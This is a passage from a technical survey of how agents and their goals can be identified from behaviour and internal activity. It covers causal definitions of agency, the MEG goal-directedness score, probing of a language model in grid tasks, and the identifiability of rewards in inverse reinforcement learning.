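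Everitt suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which can adapt without another round of evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify, but ants probably wouldn't quite. He described these ideas as half-developed. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, draws on Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. It suggests testing how a system responds to changes over different timescales, which would distinguish a species that evolves thicker fur from a person who puts on a coat.

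### What counts as a policy

For some recent systems, it is unclear whether a frozen policy counts as an agent. *Zeva* (2026) presents a robot controller whose parameters stay fixed while it is in use, but which adjusts its later actions using a record of what it saw, what it did and what effect this had. MacDermott and colleagues point out that language models can similarly learn from their prompts.

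Whether such a system changes its policy depends on how we define the policy. If the policy is the rule for the present attempt, given the record so far, it changes from one attempt to the next, and the system can be an agent. If the policy is a rule that covers the whole history, as in UAI, it never changes, because the record is only an input to it. The same applies to people, since we could describe someone's whole life as one fixed rule for responding to experience.

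An appendix to *Discovering Agents* suggests a way to draw this line in a repeated game. It includes the earlier rounds in the mechanism variables, so the policy is what the system does in the current round after learning from previous ones. A commenter on the Kenton and colleagues post objects that people can change their policy within a round, in response to a single event, and that others take this into account. For such agents, whether an event is an ordinary observation or a change of mechanism seems to be the modeller's choice.

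Ryan Carey, another researcher in the field, made a broader objection in the comments. To apply the definition to a physical system, someone has to say what counts as a policy and which of its causes count as representations of the effects of the system's actions. Carey doubted that these questions have objective answers, and thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it. Everitt agreed that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. He thought the work was valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which helps make informal arguments precise. The published abstract, which also appears in Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds to the preprint's abstract the qualification that the algorithm works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

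The choice of variables affects what the observer concludes about goals. Suppose an observer models the mouse's choice and position but leaves out the cheese. Because the mouse adapts to the ice to end up on the right, and its position has no further effects in the model, the algorithm labels the position as the mouse's utility. The observer would conclude that the mouse wants to be on the right. If the cheese then moved to the left, an AI that acted on this conclusion would take the mouse away from the cheese.

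Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables in a model affects which ones count as the decision and the utility. In their example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer works, which determines whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, or the utility if the readings are left out instead.

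### Learning more from how an agent adapts

Other researchers have used adaptation to describe agents in more detail. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, formally define the intention behind an action, based on the agent's reasons for choosing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map that gives a policy for every possible change to its environment. Even a rock fits that definition, because its map can always give the same policy. The paper separates capable agents from rocks with a further condition, "robustly capable", which requires the policy to be optimal after every change. The paper says its results also apply to non-agentic systems.

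*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses an agent's responses to reconstruct the causal structure of its environment. Its algorithm mixes two situations in which the agent would make different decisions, then finds the mixture at which the agent's decision changes.

The mouse example shows why the switching point is informative. Suppose the observer knows that the mouse wants cheese and that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but doesn't know how slippery the mouse thinks the ice is. With probability $r$, the experimenter dries the floor and puts the cheese on the left. Otherwise, nothing changes. The mouse knows $r$ but has to choose before it finds out whether the experimenter has done this.

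In the original situation, going right has an advantage of $0.8(2p-1)$. In the new one, its advantage is −1. The mouse should be indifferent when

$$0.8(2p-1)(1-r)=r$$

If the mouse switches to going left when $r$ reaches about 0.286, the observer can infer that $p=0.75$. If it doesn't switch until $r$ reaches 0.375, it is acting as if $p=0.875$, so it thinks it will slip only one time in eight. If the ice is more slippery than that, the observer has discovered a false belief. This calculation requires the observer to know already that the mouse wants cheese and to assume that it chooses optimally given its beliefs.

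## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The algorithms in *Discovering Agents* give a yes-or-no answer, which depends on the variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that we can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithms find an agent in only one of the drawings. They instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which works with ordinary causal models. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random.

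### Maximum causal entropy

An observer who knows an agent's goal can work out its best action, but can't tell from the goal alone how the agent will err. One way to model the agent's errors is to use the principle of maximum entropy, which Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among the probability distributions that fit what we know, we choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would add an assumption.

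Suppose a robot at a junction has three exits, and we know only that it picks the one with the charger 80% of the time. The maximum entropy prediction gives each wrong exit 10%, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. If we gave one wrong exit 20% and the other none, the entropy would be 0.72 bits, and we would be assuming without evidence that the robot prefers one wrong exit to the other.

Brian Ziebart and others applied this principle to IRL in 2010. They used "causal" entropy, which is the entropy of each decision given only what the agent could observe before making it. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as how many puddles a robot drives through. Among the policies that match the agent's average for every feature, it finds the one with the highest causal entropy. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, this policy has the form

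$$\pi(d\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\textstyle\sum_i w_i f_i \mid d,s\big]\Big)$$

where the $f_i$ are the features and the $w_i$ are weights that the method finds. The weighted sum serves as the inferred reward function. Ramachandran and Amir assumed an exponential rule of this kind, while here it follows from the principle.

### From inference to a score

Ziebart's method finds the weighted sum that best fits the behaviour. MEG has to score any given utility function $U$, whether or not it is a weighted sum. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy with the highest causal entropy. These policies form a family, $\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}$, which covers every level of competence. The score of the system's actual policy $\pi$ is

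$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}\in\Pi_U^{\text{maxent}}}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log\pi^{\text{maxent}}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\Big)\Big]$$

- The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before each one.
- The first logarithm measures how well the goal-based model predicts the decision.
- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, so the second logarithm measures how well a uniform guess does.
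- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what happens when the system follows its actual policy.
- The maximum selects the level of competence that predicts best.

The paper uses natural logarithms, so the score is in nats. Base-2 logarithms would give the score in bits (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and can go towards it or away from it. The utility is $+1$ if it gets the cheese and $-1$ if it doesn't. For one decision, each policy in the family gives an option a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}$, where $\beta$ sets the level of competence. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts this with certainty, and the score is $\log_2 1-\log_2\tfrac12=1$ bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does too, with $\beta=\ln 2\approx0.69$, and the score is

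$$0.8\log_2 0.8+0.2\log_2 0.2+1\approx 0.28\ \text{bits}$$

Choosing the best $\beta$ makes the units of utility irrelevant. If the observer fixed $\beta$ at 1, the second mouse would score 0.24 bits, and doubling the utilities to $+2$ and $-2$ would lower the score to $-0.18$ bits, even though the mouse would still want the same thing. With MEG, the score stays at 0.28 bits because the best $\beta$ halves. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.

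The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit for the goal of getting it. To fix this, the paper suggests optionally making the score negative when the system does worse than random.

A system that chooses uniformly at random scores 0. The highest possible score is the sum of $\log|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ over the decisions, and a system reaches it by following a policy that is uniquely the best or the worst for $U$. A system that makes ten decisions with four options each can score up to 20 bits, so longer tasks allow higher scores. The paper interprets the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the first mouse got the cheese ten times in a row, its behaviour would be 1,024 times as probable under the goal-based model as under random choice.

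A uniform guess is a much weaker baseline than the class of devices in *Agents and Devices*. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly can get the highest possible score for keeping the room at the set temperature. Dennett's lectern can also get the highest score for staying where it is if the observer models it as able to leave, but it scores 0 if the observer gives it only one option. A high score therefore means that a goal predicts the behaviour well, though a simple mechanical rule might predict it just as well.

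The score is also 0 when the system cannot influence the utility. Every policy then has the same average utility, so the family contains only the uniform policy. A mouse that turned right on every sunny day would be predictable, but it would score 0 for wanting sunshine.

### When the goal is unknown

Without knowing the goal, the observer can choose a set of target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. For example, if the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse can prefer getting it, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. Every other utility function is a rescaled version of one of these.

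The choice of target variables can change the score completely. Suppose someone tells a robot at random to go left or right, and it always obeys. If the target is only the robot's destination, the score is 0, because no fixed preference for left or right predicts its moves better than a coin toss. If the target also includes the instruction, the score is 1 bit per move.

MacDermott and colleagues leave the system's own actions out of the target variables. If actions were included, a utility function could reward whatever the system does, and every predictable system could get the highest score. For the same reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little. *Agents and Devices* instead deals with this problem by penalising complicated utility functions.

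Excluding the actions doesn't help if the other variables record them. If the target is a robot's position at every time step on a dry grid, a utility function can reward any particular path, and the robot will get the highest score for following it.

The measure doesn't separate ends from means. The paper proves that if a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system scores at least as high for those variables as for the target. The mouse on the icy floor affects whether it gets cheese only through its position, so it would score at least as high for reaching a position as for getting cheese. This can help an observer, who can look for signs of a distant goal in the system's nearer effects. But an AI that wanted to help the mouse would still have to find out whether the mouse wanted the cheese or the position for its own sake, which is what the tests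 in *Discovering Agents* are meant to determine.

### Algorithms and experiments

For a known utility function, the algorithm starts with some $\beta$ and repeats three steps:

1. It works backwards from the last decision to give each action a value. The last action's value is its expected utility. An earlier action's value also includes $\frac1\beta\log\sum e^{\beta Q}$ for the next state, where $Q$ stands for the values of the actions there. This is a smoothed version of the best value available.
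2. It gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$.
3. It compares the model's average utility with the real system's. If the real system does better, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers $\beta$.

The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has an average utility of $0.8-0.2=0.6$. At $\beta=0$, the model's average is 0, so the algorithm raises $\beta$ until the model's average is also 0.6, which happens at $\beta\approx0.69$. The predictive score has a single peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a lower one.

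When the utility function is unknown, a neural network represents it, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with $\beta$. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound. Both algorithms have to run other policies in the environment, so an observer that can only watch cannot use them.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both on CliffWorld, a four-by-ten grid where the agent must travel from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Each move has a 30% chance that wind blows the agent one extra square towards the cliff. The goal square is worth $+10$, a cliff square $-10$ and any other square $-1$. In one experiment they lengthened the goal region from one square to four, and in another they made the agent choose at random some of the time. The table gives the scores in nats.

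| Policy | Score for the real reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Random 10% of the time | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Random 30% of the time | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Random 50% of the time | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Random 90% of the time | 0.008 | 0.091 |

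The paper's explanation for the first experiment is that a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. The figures mostly fit this, although the score rises again at four squares. The best utility function the search found keeps a high score because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal with only those squares predicts its moves better. For the one-square goal, the real reward scored higher than anything the search found, which illustrates that the search gives only a lower bound.

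The policy that was random 10% of the time took the best action for the real reward most of the time, but it scored only 2.4 for that reward. This is probably partly because the goal-based models predict fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, whereas the policy's random actions were as frequent beside the cliff as anywhere else. For the same policy, the search found a utility function that scored 26.1, so an observer that took the best-fitting utility function as the agent's goal would have rejected the real reward.

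Scores also depend on which parts of the environment the system visits, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores. The paper suggests that testing a system under interventions, as *Discovering Agents* does, might separate true goals from those that fit only in familiar conditions, but leaves this to future work.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

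Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are puzzles about maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) itself. In a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. MEG therefore gives every mouse a score of 0. They object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. A defender of MEG can accept this, because a score of 0 means that this grid provides no evidence. We could learn more by putting the mouse in a grid with cheese.

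They also imagine a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes, and suggest that whether it counts as goal-directed depends on how we model its choices. But if the goal is simply to reach the black hole, the score is 0 however we model them, because both choices have the same utility and so the family contains only the uniform policy.

The vagueness of goals is a harder problem. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. We can test some of these alternatives by changing the cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand, then measuring how goal-directed the mouse is toward each one. But someone has to think of the alternatives first, and there is always a more detailed goal to consider.

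Another objection concerns systems with several agents. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice that decide simultaneously while each observes the other's decision, which creates a cycle in the causal graph that MEG doesn't allow. That example seems impossible, since neither mouse could observe a decision that the other was still making. If they take turns, the cycle disappears. But a mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing, and to recognise this, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the computation this requires grows very quickly.

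Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that goal-directedness isn't objective depends on what "objective" means. Two observers who choose the same decisions, targets and environment will calculate the same MEG, so it is objective in roughly Dennett's sense. The two sides also agree on more than the critique's title suggests. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. The critique is still serious for an AI that has to find agents by itself, because the AI would need a principled way to choose the variables, and MEG doesn't supply one.

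Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, looking at features such as persistence. They would not have to attribute a specific goal in advance, but they would still need a criterion for deciding which behaviour was goal-directed.

### Evidence from inside the system

MEG calculates the best actions from the true environment, so it can miss a goal that a system pursues with false beliefs. If a mouse walks straight to where it thinks the cheese is, but its beliefs are unrelated to the cheese's real location, the mouse scores 0 for wanting cheese. Looking inside the system might reveal what it believes.

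Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found this way. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it, though they acknowledge that the result might reflect the type of classifier they used as the probe. Classifying data points is also a very limited kind of goal.

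In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what a network computes while it pursues a task. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

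The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only these runs might think the model wanted keys.

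They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Given a square's coordinates and the activity just before the model began its written reasoning, a probe classified the square as a wall, open floor, the goal or the model's own position. The better probe was right for about 70% of squares. It located the goal and the model only roughly, but its best guesses were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

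On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, which represents what the model seemed to believe about the grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be luck, however. One or two of the four moves are usually optimal on any map, so even an unrelated map might match a quarter to a half of the wrong moves. In most conditions, the real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did.

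Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before. It rarely recovered longer plans, predicting the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but a fairer comparison might have been guessing that the model would keep moving in the same direction, since routes often continue in a straight line.

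A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choice of moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The maps are therefore correlated with the model's behaviour but haven't been shown to influence it.

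The study also tested a goal that the researchers had given the model, in a grid it could see completely. When they hid most of the grid, the model backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends, so they left that case to future work. A mostly hidden grid would better test whether probes can recover beliefs, because the model would have to remember what it had seen and guess the rest.

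Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for agency in how a system's response to its input changes. They divide systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts directly to its present input. A Class II system can also have a memory, but its rule for responding is fixed. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own output:

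$$R_t=\mathcal T_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal T_{t+1}=\mathcal G(\mathcal T_t,R_t)$$

Here $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ is the output, $\mathcal T_t$ is the current rule, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $\mathcal G$ is the way the rule adapts. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent has to be in Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. They simulated a thermostat-like switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past inputs), and a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity. When the input changed direction, the switch responded instantly and the ordinary memristor responded after a constant delay. The adaptive memristor's delay kept growing, a sign that its response was changing.

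The paper rejects the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, but its classes depend on how we describe the system. For example, the adaptive memristor's sensitivity follows fixed equations. If we treat the sensitivity as part of the device's memory, the rule never changes, and the device belongs in Class II. The same ambiguity arose over whether a frozen policy can count as adaptive. The lines between classes are hard to draw even in the paper's own examples, which put on/off thermostats in both Class I and Class II. The proposal can also conflict with MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese by a fixed rule would get the highest possible MEG score but would fail the test for Class III.

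### Definitions of goal and belief

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, defines terms that an observer needs when looking for beliefs inside a system. An agent has a world-model, which gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state of the world and describes how actions change that state. The agent's belief at a given time is a probability distribution over the hidden states, based on what it has seen and done so far. For example, a robot with its map upside down has a wrong world-model, while its uncertainty about which square it is on is part of its belief.

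Levine presents two views of what a goal is and how beliefs change. In the first, from economics and game theory, the goal is a utility function over complete histories, and the agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' theorem. In the second, from theoretical neuroscience, the agent can hold only certain kinds of belief and adopts the one closest to the exact Bayesian answer. For example, a robot that must always be certain of its position would settle on a square with a probability of 60% over one with 40%. The second view lets an observer describe an agent's mental limits separately from its goal.

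The goal in the second view is a probability distribution $g$ over observations, which gives high probability to those the agent would like to receive. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$ with a low value of

$$\mathcal F(\pi)=\sum_t\mathbb E\big[-\log g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation and $z_t$ is the hidden state at time $t$. The first sum is how surprising the agent's expected observations would be if $g$ were true. The second is how much the agent expects those observations to tell it about the hidden states. If a robot's $g$ gives "battery full" a probability of 0.9 and "battery empty" 0.1, a full battery has a surprise of 0.15 bits and an empty one 3.32 bits. The robot therefore tries to keep its battery full, but may also take a detour to check where it is.

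The two views are closely related. If we set the utility of a history to $\sum_t\log g(x_t)$, minimising the first sum is the same as maximising expected utility. The second sum adds a direct preference for information, whereas in the first view the agent values information only for its use in planning.

These definitions specify what an observer would have to infer, but they aren't enough to establish whether a particular system has goals and beliefs, and they don't guarantee that the observer could infer these from the system's behaviour. Levine notes that without further assumptions this inference is impossible even in principle, because the same behaviour fits many different pairs of world-model and goal.

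## What behaviour reveals about a goal

The ambiguity that Levine describes exists even in the easiest case for IRL, when the observer knows which system is the agent, what it can do and how the world responds. If the agent is also perfectly rational and the observer has seen everything it does, many goals will still fit its behaviour.

### Goals that fit a perfect agent

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* works out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) restate the result in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If $R$ lists the reward of each state, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if every action $a$ satisfies

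$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, $P_a$ is the table when it takes action $a$ instead, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The condition therefore holds when no action, in any state, leads to next states with a higher average value than following the policy does.

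Suppose a robot moves between a hall, a kitchen and a charging room. At each step it can stay where it is or go to either of the other rooms. It always goes to the charging room and stays there. For this policy, the condition only requires the charging room's reward to be at least as high as the hall's and the kitchen's, so the observer learns nothing about how those two rewards compare with each other.

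A reward of zero everywhere also passes, because it makes both sides of the inequality zero. An agent with this reward has no preference between policies, so every policy is optimal for it. Amin and Singh point out that more experiments don't rule out this reward, since it passes in every environment. They therefore require an IRL algorithm to find the right reward only for agents that have preferences.

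This problem comes partly from treating optimality as all or nothing. In Bayesian IRL, an agent with zero reward chooses at random. The probability that it would move to the charging room ten times in a row is only 1 in 59,049, so zero reward would soon become an implausible explanation of such behaviour.

Amin and Singh also show that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which policies are optimal. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard this as a choice of units, like choosing between dollars and cents. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travellers' choices, notes that adding a constant is harmless only if the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the gridworld from the first section, a run ends when the robot reaches the charger.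 If every move gave an extra reward of 1, going straight to the charger would be worth 2.8 and wandering forever would be worth 10, so the robot would never arrive.

### Shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add a term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

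$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In the three-room example, the original reward is 1 for every step that ends in the charging room, and the discount factor is 0.9. The kitchen has a potential of 10, and the other rooms have a potential of 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From the hall to the charging room, or staying there | 1 | 1 |
| Into the kitchen from another room | 0 | 9 |
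| Staying in the kitchen | 0 | −1 |
| From the kitchen to the charging room | 1 | −9 |
| From the kitchen to the hall | 0 | −10 |
| Any other step | 0 | 0 |

Shaping changes the value of every route from a given room by the same amount, so it never changes which route is best. This holds even though the shaped reward seems to describe a robot that likes entering the kitchen and dislikes leaving it. From the hall, going straight to the charging room and staying there is worth 10 under either reward function, and going through the kitchen first is worth 9. Under the shaped reward, the robot gains 9 on entering the kitchen and loses 10 on leaving a step later, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel.

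Does an agent that makes mistakes give more away? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) answer this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's value, including a bonus for keeping later choices varied, and $\lambda$ sets how random the agent is. They prove that for any function $v$ of the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and makes $v$ the value of each state:

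$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

The observer can choose $v$ freely. With three rooms and three possible moves from each, the observer has nine rewards to find, but the policy provides only six independent probabilities. That leaves three unknowns, one for each room.

Setting $v$ to zero makes the reward for each action equal to $\lambda$ times the logarithm of how often the agent takes it. If the robot in the hall moves to the charging room 80% of the time, it could be planning to recharge, or it could get its reward from the move itself and never plan ahead. These two kinds of robot would behave differently if someone moved the charger.

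*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour in one environment fixes such rewards only up to shaping, so this ambiguity remains however much of that behaviour the observer sees. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the observer also can't learn the rewards for things the agent never does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) picks out one reward function by adding a normalisation. The normalisation is a convention, so an AI shouldn't treat the resulting reward function as a discovery about what the agent wants.

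The lecture note also shows that the ambiguity nearly disappears if the reward depends only on the current state. Shaping is then possible only when the added term doesn't depend on the action. In the three rooms, each move leads to a different room, so the term depends on the action unless all the potentials are equal. The observer could therefore recover the rewards up to a constant, including how the hall compares with the kitchen. So an observer can learn more from a robot whose mistakes follow a known rule than from a perfect one. But the assumption about the reward excludes any agent that cares how it gets somewhere as well as where it ends up.

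### Watching the agent in other environments

Shaping depends on the discount factor, so observing a second robot with the same goal but a lower discount factor could show which reward function is right. With a discount factor of 0.5, the best plan under the original reward is still to go straight to the charging room, which is worth 2, while going through the kitchen is worth 1. Under the shaped reward from the table, the best plan would be to enter the kitchen and stay there, which is worth 8. Cao and colleagues prove that, for the kind of agent they study, two different discount factors or two sufficiently different environments are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

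Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design environments with any transition probabilities can learn everything about the reward except its units from a small, logarithmic number of experiments.

A simple scheme shows why so few experiments can be enough. Suppose the observer knows that the charging room is the best room and the hall the worst, and sets their rewards to 1 and 0. The observer builds a world in which the robot, starting in the kitchen, can stay there forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads to the charging room forever with probability 0.5 and otherwise to the hall forever. If the robot stays, the kitchen's reward is at least 0.5, and the next gamble raises the probability of the charging room to 0.75. Ten such experiments determine the kitchen's reward to within about a thousandth. In a house with a hundred rooms, each experiment could include a separate gamble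 for every room.

An observer cannot freely redesign a person's world. Amin and Singh show that when the observer can choose only from a fixed set of environments, a greedy strategy of always choosing the most informative one next does nearly as well as possible.

An observer often doesn't need to know the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments let a learned reward transfer to new ones even when the observer can't fully identify it. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an AI that acts for a person in a series of tasks and gets a demonstration whenever its choice surprises them. The AI aims to cause few surprises, so ambiguity about the reward is harmless if it never affects the AI's choices. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise seeks only a reward that approximately preserves a player's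 best responses to the other player.

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into behaviour.

### When the model of the agent is slightly wrong

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that most IRL algorithms use one of three models of the agent. In these models, none of which fits real people exactly, the agent is optimal, is "Boltzmann-rational" (the rule of Ramachandran and Amir), or maximises reward plus causal entropy.

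*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses which errors in an observer's model of an agent still let the observer infer the agent's reward accurately enough. A lenient standard requires only that the inferred reward have the same best policies as the true one, while a strict standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

The optimality model fails both standards if it is even slightly wrong. If the three-room robot goes to the kitchen by mistake once in a hundred moves, an observer who assumes a perfect agent must conclude that the two moves are equally good, because a perfect agent would never choose the worse one.

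The Boltzmann model does better, meeting the lenient standard whenever the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But under the strict standard, the model can be wrong only about how random the agent is. Suppose the robot slips equally often into the hall and the kitchen, which is flooded and would destroy it. An observer using the Boltzmann model would infer that the two rooms are equally bad. That makes no difference while the charging room is available, but if that room were closed, an AI trying to help the robot would have no reason to keep the robot out of the kitchen.

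Skalse and Abate (2024) went on to measure such errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and conclude that a very mild error in the model of the agent can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. Errors in the model of the world can also distort the inferred reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that if the observer leaves out relevant facts, the learned reward may reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints. For example, a driver who avoids a road because she wrongly thinks it's closed would seem to dislike the road.

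### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that data and a preference for simplicity aren't enough for an observer to learn both an agent's goal and its way of making decisions.

A person can be described as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and $p$ is the planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and biases. The observer knows the person's complete policy $\pi$ and wants to find the pair that produced it. A pair is compatible with the evidence if $p(R)=\pi$.

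Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its reward and outputs $\pi$. Without further assumptions, the observer can't even keep the possible loss small. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function gives it at least half the worst possible loss.

Suppose someone sets an alarm for six every night, turns it off every morning and sleeps until eight. The table gives five pairs that all produce exactly this behaviour, and shows what an AI would try to do if it adopted the reward in each pair.

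| Planner | Reward | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in when sleepy | Getting up at six | Help the person get up |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Keep everything as it is |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for others | Stop the person doing whatever they normally do |
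| Ignores rewards and follows a built-in policy | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| The first planner, but aiming for the opposite of its reward | Not getting up at six | Keep the person in bed |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. They measure how simple a pair is by the length of the shortest program that outputs its description, and argue that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

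First, no compatible pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy. If the shortest program for the policy is 1,000 bits long and it takes 20 bits to write "run this planner on this reward", every compatible pair needs at least 980 bits. A smaller pair plus those 20 bits would make a program for the policy shorter than 1,000 bits.

Second, turning the policy into a degenerate pair adds few bits. The indifferent planner consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. If the instruction and the zero reward add 30 bits to the policy's 1,000, the pair takes 1,030 bits, within 50 bits of the minimum. If the first pair in the table took 1,200 bits, the universal prior would give the pair with the indifferent planner $2^{170}$ times as much weight.

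The last pair in the table reverses the signs of both planner and reward, which takes only a few bits. If it takes 10 bits, the prior odds between a person's goal and its opposite are at most 1,024 to 1 in either direction. More observation can't change these odds, because the original and reversed pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Watching the person in many environments doesn't help here, because the policy already covers every situation, including what the person would do if someone paid them to get up.

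### Replies to the simplicity result

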